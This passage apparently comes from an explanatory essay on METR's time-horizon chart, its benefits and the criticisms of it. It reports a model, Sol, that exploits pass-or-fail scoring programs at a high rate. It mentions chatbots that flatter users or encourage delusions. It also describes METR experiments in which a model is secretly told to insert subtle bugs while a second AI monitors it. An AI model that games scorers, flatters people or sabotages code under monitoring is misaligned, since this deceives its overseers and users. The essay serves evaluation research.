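If laboratories train models on tasks that programs can check, and evaluators test them on the same kind of task, both may miss the same weaknesses. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about training and evaluation methods that judge an agent's individual steps. If both share assumptions about what counts as progress, they can make the same errors, and their agreement then provides no reassurance. Sol is an example of how this can happen with pass-or-fail scoring. An exploit that gets past the scoring program counts as a success until a reviewer finds it, and training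 with a similar program could reward the same behaviour. METR points out that the instructions in its scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's high cheating rate may not come from training alone.

METR has begun to move away from pass-or-fail scoring in the judgment tasks that came with TH2 and in the expenditure horizon. The Decoder presents finer-grained results as one of the expenditure horizon's main advantages.

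Another possible drawback is that time horizons draw attention away from risks unrelated to task length. Steinhardt argues that evaluators measure sycophancy, deception and the reinforcement of users' delusions only ad hoc, if at all. A chatbot can flatter a user or encourage a delusion in a single reply, and its time horizon would not reveal the problem. It is much harder to show that METR's chart caused this neglect, because these behaviours are difficult to define and score, and researchers might have neglected them anyway. METR has also studied other dangers, including in a series of experiments where its researchers gave a model an ordinary programming job along with a secret instruction to do something harmful, such as inserting a subtle bug, while a second AI system watched for signs of it.

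### Legibility and rigour

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Its author works at METR, so the praise is weak evidence, but outsiders also credit METR's time-horizon chart with reaching people whom other benchmarks had not. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described it in 2025 as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Readers understand hours and minutes without explanation, unlike points on a capability index.

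Witkin, who quotes Wang, sees this popularity as the problem. He considers it a worrying sign of "how easily flawed research can win even expert assent" when it gives a "sheen of rigor" to a story that people already accept. Rishi Bommasani's remark that the evaluations were "hugely influential" is compatible with this criticism, because it concerns how widely the chart spread and not whether the measurement is sound.

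Steinhardt disagrees with Witkin more directly, since his comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve implies that the chart deserves its influence. But Steinhardt, an expert in evaluation, was also among those who took more from the chart than it measures. He moves from METR's trend to agents that complete week-long or month-long tasks "unsupervised" or autonomously, without mentioning that a 50% horizon implies failure half the time.

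Lee gives another example that supports Witkin's side. He thinks the chart, especially the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress in early 2026, despite warnings from METR's own staff about noise.

METR's chart won more trust than its early evidence justified, but Witkin's account leaves out how much critics relied on METR's openness to show where that trust was misplaced. Witkin himself used METR's public repository to check which tasks might have appeared in training data, and Nguyen and Fithian needed its published results for their reanalysis. Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's or Google's internal success rates, because those companies publish only summaries, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released even comparable summaries.
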